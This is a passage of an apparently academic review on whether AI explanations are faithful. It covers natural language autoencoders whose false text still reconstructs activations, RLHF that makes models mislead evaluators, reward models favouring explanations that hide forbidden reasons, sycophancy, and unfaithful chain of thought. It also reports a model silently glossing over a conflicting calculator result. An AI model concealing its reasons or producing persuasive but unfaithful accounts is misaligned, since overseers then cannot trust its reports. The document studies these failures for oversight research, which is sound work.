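A small code book shows how a reconstructor can rebuild activations perfectly from false text. In this invented example, a model reads three texts, and two different NLAs describe its activations.

| Text | First NLA | Second NLA | Vector rebuilt by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | "baking" | "a royal wedding" | (1, 0) |
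| A football report | "football" | "a tax return" | (0, 1) |
| A weather forecast | "weather" | "a sea voyage" | (−1, 0) |

Everything the second NLA writes is false, but its reconstructor has learned that "a royal wedding" stands for (1, 0), so it makes no errors. The same trick works on any NLA. Let $\pi$ be a rule that swaps each description for a different one, and let the new reconstructor be $R'(d) = R(\pi^{-1}(d))$, which undoes the swap before reading. Then

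$$\lVert h - R'(\pi(z)) \rVert^2 = \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

for every activation, and the loss is unchanged. Paraphrasing would not necessarily expose such a code either. A reconstructor that responds to meaning could treat "the marriage of a king" just like "a royal wedding". Anthropic's rewriting tests therefore count against codes hidden in the wording, but not against codes made of false statements.

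Šekrst and Geld distinguish the part of an explanation that identifies an activation from the part that describes what the activation does. This distinction applies even when there is no code. In their example, an explanation says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the rest would not make the reconstruction worse, and replacing it with a false account, in which the model is estimating the reader's social class, would matter only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

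One could object that editing an NLA explanation can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation for the carrot couplet, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference. The next line then rhymed with "mouse" about half the time. In another experiment, the user had asked for odd numbers, but the model gave even ones, which its prompt said would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made it give odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word identified a different state and that the steering, not the reconstruction score, showed what that state does. This seems right, although identifying a state and describing what it does are not always separable. If an activation holds a plan to write "rabbit", naming the rabbit identifies the activation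 and describes much of its role.

The gap matters more for a claim about motives. Opus 4.6 once worked out that a sum came to 491, received 492 from a rigged calculator and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's features confirmed that it had registered the discrepancy, but does not appear to settle whether it had planned to deceive.

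Anthropic advises treating explanations as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that this safeguard is weakest where people most want to use NLAs. Researchers can check a hypothesis about a rhyme by steering, but no record exists of whether a deployed model has a hidden goal or believes someone is testing it.

Two studies tried to measure how much individual claims matter. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to judge pairs of explanations, choosing the one that rebuilt a vector closer to the real activation. The correct explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so the result could be chance.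 These false edits increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, much less than the 1.78 degrees added by light paraphrases that kept every claim true.

The 60.2% is a poor estimate of how well the judge would tell true claims from false ones, and it may be too low. Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true, but by Lek and colleagues' count, more than nine in ten claims from Anthropic's NLA for this model are not supported by the text. If the original claim was already false, the judge is only comparing two false claims. The comparison still shows that changing a single claim barely affects reconstruction.

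*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed 1,517 specific claims in explanations from a released NLA for the same model, one at a time, and found that only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, since a control showed that the method often missed information known to be in the activation. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) instead swapped all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation for others of the same kind. On one of Anthropic's public NLAs, this lowered the explained variance by 0.39, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.10. The two findings seem to conflict but may be compatible, because many small effects can add up, and swapping every quotation also changes the quoted last words, which seem to carry much of the information.

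Dingeto also found real code books, in an artificial setting where stories and market scenes were built from templates so that the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with the standard method, the NLA's reconstruction came to depend on false wording in the explanations. An independently trained reconstructor given the same explanations depended much less on the false wording but still depended on the true claims. Denamganaï found little sign of a private vocabulary in the Qwen NLA. Having an outside model rewrite an explanation typically worsened the reconstruction by only 2% as much as substituting another conversation's explanation did. That test would miss a code carried by the meaning of an explanation rather than its wording, because a rewrite keeps the meaning. Swapping the reconstructor, as Dingeto did, might detect such a code.

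### Proposed repairs

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual loss ignores some of what an explanation conveys. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and that the explanation correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor must return a single vector of length 1, and if it guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the errors would be 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. In general, the lowest possible average error is

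$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert ,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the mean of all the activations that fit the explanation $z$. Information that leaves the mean unchanged earns no reward.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to model the whole distribution of activations that fit an explanation. It receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation,

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon , \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1 ,$$

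where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and it has to work out what the noise was. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" now settles the matter. The verbaliser's reward adds up the reconstructor's success over many levels of noise. In the four-direction example, the explanation gains about $\log 2$, which is the information in halving the possibilities.

The table compares Anthropic's released NLAs with the researchers' own versions. The accuracy column shows how often a judge could answer questions about the text from the explanation alone.

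| Model and NLA | Accuracy | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, usual loss | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, released | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B, usual loss | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
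| Apertus-v1.5-8B, usual loss | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer false claims on every model with almost no drop in accuracy, though most of its claims are still false. On a separate task, predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, it did slightly worse on two models and slightly better on the third. It mainly keeps false claims near or below their level at the start of reinforcement learning, whereas they increase under the usual loss. The four-direction argument explains why the new reward credits more information, but not why the text should become more truthful. The code book would defeat this reward as easily as the old one. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that unsupported wording can still earn reward and that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the improvement.

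A more direct repair is to reward explanations for being true. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* added a reward term for the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also occur in the text. Over 800 training steps on Qwen 3.6-27B, that share rose from 12% to 42% while the explained variance stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42, so the false names had evidently not been necessary to reach that level. The check covers only exact matches, so a verbaliser could satisfy it by naming things from the text that have no bearing on what the model is doing. Lek and colleagues avoided rewards based on the source text for a related reason, because such rewards could pull explanations away from what the activation itself contains. This kind of reward also cannot check claims about plans or motives. Denamganaï suggests training explanations to favour a true account over similar but false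 ones, which requires someone to know which account is true.

Šekrst and Geld would keep the training the same but change how people report the results. They would put the part of an explanation that identifies an activation in one field and the part that describes its role in another, marked as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. To test a claim, researchers could edit it, reconstruct the activation from both versions of the explanation and steer the model with the difference, as Anthropic did with the rabbit. Reports would also include the error rate for claims that people can check, as a minimum for the error rate of claims they can't.

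Dingeto changes the model instead of the NLA. In this method, called RECAP, small linear classifiers read the model's activations during training and predict chosen facts $y$, such as which words occurred recently. The model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\, \mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta),\, y\big),$$

where the left-hand term is its ordinary loss for predicting text, the right-hand term is the classifiers' error and $w$ sets the balance. The model therefore learns to keep those facts where a simple classifier can find them. In the artificial setting, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the code books did not appear.

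The benefit was partial on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. The NLA's statements about the chosen words were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of the model. A newly trained classifier, or probe, was much more reliable than the NLA's text. When used to check that text, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% in the ordinary model. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who replaced a true word with a false one, choosing the replacement that least harmed the reconstruction. The probe still ranked true above false 95% of the time, but in the ordinary model it did no better than chance.

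With 64 chosen words, any loss in text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. But the method covers only content chosen in advance, it cannot be added to a finished model without further training, and its effect wears off within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning if the classifiers are removed. It also shows only what an activation contains, not what the model does with it. When Dingeto altered the activations at the layer that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed, so an explanation could pass a check with the probe and still name something the model hardly used.

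## What rewarding convincing explanations selects for

Training rewards an NLA for reconstructing activations, whether or not anyone finds its text convincing. Many other explanations are kept only if someone likes them. A researcher who compares several saliency methods may keep the one with the clearest pictures. Engineers may tune a tool to do better on a proxy, for example by training attention to match human highlights. A company may train a language model on people's ratings of its answers and the reasons it gives for them.

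A researcher who picks from finished methods can only get the explanations those methods already produce, while tuning a method can create new ones. Training the model itself can also change the computation that its explanations describe. This could make the explanations more faithful if the model comes to work the way they describe, but training could also change the explanations without changing the computation.

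### A model of selection

Suppose that a judge gives each explanation a score

$$S = F + P ,$$

where $F$ is its faithfulness and $P$ is its persuasiveness, meaning everything else that makes the judge like it. Both have an average of 0 and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Faithfulness has a standard deviation of 1 and persuasiveness one of 2. The average faithfulness of explanations with a score of $s$ is then

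$$\mathbb{E}[F \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}\, s = \frac{1 + 2\rho}{5 + 4\rho}\, s .$$

The table also gives the expected result of keeping the best-scoring explanation out of ten.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Faithfulness per extra point of score | Faithfulness of the best of ten | Persuasiveness of the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | +0.69 | +2.75 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | +2.67 |
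| −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.54 | +2.72 |

The winners are about equally persuasive in all three cases, so their persuasiveness does not reveal whether selection made them more faithful or less.

Faithfulness and persuasiveness could plausibly be negatively correlated when an AI model's real reasons are ones that people dislike. In Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example, a faithful explanation would have to mention the prejudice about the word "Iran". But in this statistical model, selection lowers faithfulness only if $\rho < -\sigma_F/\sigma_P$, where $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_P$ are the standard deviations of faithfulness and persuasiveness. This would be impossible if the two varied equally. The effect of selection also depends on whether the judge can check the explanation against the AI model. If that made the score $3F + P$, each extra point of score would bring 0.375 points of faithfulness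 even at a correlation of −0.75.

The normal distribution matters because it makes the relation a straight line, so stronger selection always pushes faithfulness in the same direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a result without this assumption. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any trait $g$ of a model's responses. If training pursues a reward $r$ with strength $\beta$, and penalises departures from the original model, the ideal outcome changes the average of $g$ by

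$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]} ,$$

where both quantities refer to the model before training. When $\beta$ is small, the trait increases if responses that have it earn more reward on average. When $\beta$ is large, a few responses with extreme rewards can dominate and reverse the direction.

Suppose half of all candidate explanations are faithful and score 1. Of the unfaithful half, 90% score 0 and 10% score 5. Faithful explanations score higher on average (1 against 0.5). Someone who keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates gets a faithful one with probability $0.95^N - 0.45^N$, the chance that no candidate scores 5 and at least one scores 1.

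| Candidates compared | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is faithful | 50% | 70% | 77% | 44% | 4% |

Mild selection helps here and strong selection does great harm. Someone who tested only up to four candidates would expect further improvement.

### Whether judges can tell

Rewarding convincing explanations favours faithful ones only to the extent that judges can recognise them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this on the reasoning that language models write before they answer. They asked people which steps in a text had influenced later steps, and determined the right answers by measuring the effects of changes to the text. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority was right only 42% of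 the time.

Most studies of judges test instead whether an explanation helps people recognise a wrong answer. This is different from testing whether the explanation is faithful, because a model can faithfully explain a wrong answer. But the studies show what makes people approve of an answer, and in much of today's training that approval determines the reward.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, another model's argument that the answer was right, or that other model's arguments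 for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But R1's reasoning raised it only for right answers, and people who saw that reasoning distinguished right from wrong about as well as those who saw both sides. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements,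 so the differences in how often people accepted wrong answers could all be due to chance.

People in the study also said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. R1's reasoning may be an unreliable account of its computation, but the one-sided argument came from a different model that played no part in producing the answer. A company that rewarded explanations for this kind of helpfulness would favour the one-sided arguments.

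An earlier study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. The judge's knowledge probably also matters. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that medical terminology might convince a layperson, while a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning behind it.

Language models now do much of this judging. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can process images. Each model saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers varied only the explanation that came with each answer.

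| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

To separate leniency from skill, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If $w$ is the share of wrong answers rejected and $r$ the share of right answers rejected, they are

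$$d' = z(w) - z(r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(w) + z(r)\big] ,$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the judge distinguishes right from wrong answers better, and a lower $c$ means that it accepts more of everything. With the average rates in the table, a plain justification moves $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84 and $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61. The judges became more lenient, with no clear change in skill.

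Explanations misled the judges only when they supported the particular answer. Generic text made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning about a different picture made them much stricter. Across 41 persuasion techniques, ratings of how rhetorical the arguments were did not correlate with how far they misled the judges. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but some models improved a lot and others not at all.

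### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the original model to score well on the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Paid evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

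Training with a reward model based on general human preferences raised evaluators' approval of answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed correctness. Evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. A reward model trained for this task gave a similar increase, from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models sometimes invented quotations or selected only the evidence that supported their answers. In a programming task, where the reward came from passing two simple tests, evaluators also approved more programs after training, although the programs were no more correct.

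In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that much of the effect may come from the set-up. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 during training, and GPT-4o judged that the correct answer could not be determined in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never received the passage. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not assess whether it had, so training could reward only arguments that sounded good.

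Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human evaluations, the programming task or the task-specific reward model. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information.

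The two results are compatible. In the selection model, a judge who cannot check anything gives a score of $P$ alone, so training can increase only persuasiveness. A judge with access to the evidence also puts some weight on correctness. Wen and colleagues therefore demonstrated what can happen when neither the model nor the judge has the necessary information, a narrower finding than their title suggests. Training on approval has also gone wrong in a real product. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic.

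Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested whether rewards make explanations hide the reasons for an answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a mathematical problem along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. The reward model gave a lower score to a response that admitted using the solution, but still gave a high score to a correct response that concealed its use. A negative correlation between faithfulness and persuasiveness could arise in this way.

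The researchers sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one the reward model preferred. They also replaced the solution with an unrelated one to see how much the model depended on it. In a second task, the model had to choose a pronoun for a person without relying on stereotypes about their profession, and they replaced the profession with a neutral word.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
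|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Maths: loss of accuracy without the solution | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Maths: explanations that admit using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: fall in stereotyped answers without the profession | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |
| Pronouns: explanations that mention the profession's influence | 23.3% | 30.3% |

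The pronoun task gives the clearer evidence. Selection nearly tripled the profession's effect on the answers, but admissions rose by only seven points. In the maths task, admissions of using the solution were already very rare before selection, and selection slightly reduced the model's dependence on it. Training on the reward model's preferences, instead of only selecting responses, widened the gap in seven of eight comparisons, and admissions did not rise to match. Ferreira and colleagues then showed the reward model whether the answer changed when they removed the forbidden information. This reduced the misleading explanations, because the reward no longer depended only on how the response read.

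### Training a model to have better-looking explanations

In explanation-guided learning, researchers add a term to a model's loss that rewards explanations for agreeing with a human annotation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} .$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanation term. Researchers hope that the model will also start to use the annotated evidence. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on images of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. During training, each type of clothing tended to appear with a particular coloured square, background or colour cast, which a classifier could use as a shortcut. The researchers tested the trained classifiers on images where these cues were random.

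Two of the methods penalised saliency maps for highlighting anything outside the clothing or for failing to match its outline. They increased the share of the map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy when the shortcuts were absent by at most 1.6 points. A method that used the same annotations to isolate the clothing, and trained the classifier on that alone, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but made the maps only modestly more plausible. The researchers chose each $\lambda$ using the same accuracy they report, which probably inflates all of these gains.

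Faithfulness was measured by altering parts of the image in the order of importance that the map gave them. It did not reliably rise or fall with either plausibility or accuracy. In one setting with a strongly correlated background, training on the cut-out clothing made a classifier more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but all six types of explanation became less faithful.

When the shortcut was a coloured square, combining all the methods made the classifier depend more on the clothing and less on the square. Its explanations highlighted the clothing much more, yet they became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the explanations towards the clothing more than it had shifted the classifier. The original explanations could be more faithful because they highlighted the square that the classifier was using. The researchers describe this as an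 example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise it.

These results count against using plausibility as the target, but human annotations still helped, especially when they changed the evidence available to the model. That worked for the square and many of the backgrounds, which researchers can cut away, but less well for a colour cast that also covers the clothing.

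### Rewarding only the answer

Developers train many current models to reason in writing and reward them only for correct final answers. Because the reward doesn't depend on whether a judge likes the reasoning, this training avoids one cause of misleading reasoning. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) looked at cases where a cue in the prompt had influenced a model's answer. DeepSeek R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. In another experiment, they found signs that reward models make responses less faithful, which might explain part of the difference.

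A reward for correct answers also gives the model no reason to use what it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short at each of its $T$ tokens and making the model answer at once:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_k,\, p_T\big) .$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns, after $k$ tokens of reasoning, to the answer it eventually gives, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities. A model that stayed 90% sure from start to finish would score 0, which suggests that the reasoning played no part in the answer. A second measure is whether another model can reach the same answer from the reasoning, with and without the question.

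The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 reasoning tasks. The first measure fell on 19 of them and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. On the tasks where both ended up very low, a version trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well or better, so the model had apparently learned to do without reasoning. On a matrix manipulation task, for example, accuracy could improve while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

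*RFEval* (2026) also found that adding this kind of reinforcement learning after supervised training consistently reduced the faithfulness of reasoning in two families of models. These results do not contradict Chua and Evans, because a model can be more likely to mention a cue and still write steps that it doesn't need.

### Rewarding explanations that predict the model

Training explanations is most defensible when the reward depends on the model's behaviour instead of a judge's taste. Hase and Potts (2026) turned the prediction test into such a reward in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what it would have answered without the cue. Training rewarded reasoning that led to a correct prediction, and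 the first model rewrote its own misleading reasoning to provide better examples.

The score for these cues was

$$\sqrt{\text{share of real influences detected} \times \text{share of non-influences recognised}} .$$

A model that always listed the cue as an influence would be right whenever the cue had an effect and wrong whenever it didn't, and would score 0. Training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by about 35 points. Unlike a reward for convincing text, this reward penalises a sensible explanation if it predicts the wrong behaviour.

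The gain was much smaller on more general questions, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely one, where prediction improved by only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer. Perhaps the models learned to report one kind of cue and not to describe their reasoning in general. Hase and Potts show that reasoning can become more informative about behaviour, which helps anyone monitoring a model, but predicting an output does not establish how the model computed it.

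Other researchers have rewarded more direct measures of whether the model uses its reasoning. Yu and colleagues added their two measures to the reward and raised both without losing accuracy. Since they judged success by the same measures they rewarded, a better test is whether measures left out of training improve too. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports such a test with two families of measures, one based on intervening on the written reasoning and the other on the model's parameters. Training for the first improved the second in 40 of 48 cases, though by widely varying amounts. Training for the second improved the first in 47 of 55.

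A reward for faithfulness can also fail. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when disturbing its reasoning changed what it did. Most of that effect came from breaking the expected format, so the model could earn the reward by depending on some reasoning being present, whatever its content. Faithfulness did not measurably improve. Results also varied more between seeds than between rewards, so comparing single runs could easily have suggested a success. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that rewards for faithfulness and for correct answers each worked alone but seemed to cancel each other out when combined, unlike in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

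### Whether stronger selection makes explanations worse

These experiments show that rewarding approval can increase persuasiveness without improving correctness, that a reward model can favour explanations that hide a forbidden reason, and that training can improve the look of a saliency map more than it improves the model behind it. There is much less evidence for the further prediction that stronger selection will make such problems worse.

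Ferreira and colleagues varied the strength of selection from one candidate to 16. As selection increased, dependence on the forbidden information grew in the pronoun task but shrank slightly in the maths task. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored responses higher for agreeing with a user's false belief, and that optimising against these models changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. This supports their account of sycophancy, but they did not measure whether explanations were faithful. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, training against a better-informed reward model made answers more accurate, so more optimisation is not harmful in itself.

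The prediction depends on how faithful the highest-scoring explanations are, and an average over all explanations reveals little about that. Before any training, researchers could sample many explanations from a model, have the judge score them, and test the faithfulness of the top 1% separately from the rest. If the top 1% were less faithful than the top 10%, selecting more strongly from that model's explanations would probably reduce faithfulness, even if faithful explanations scored higher on average.
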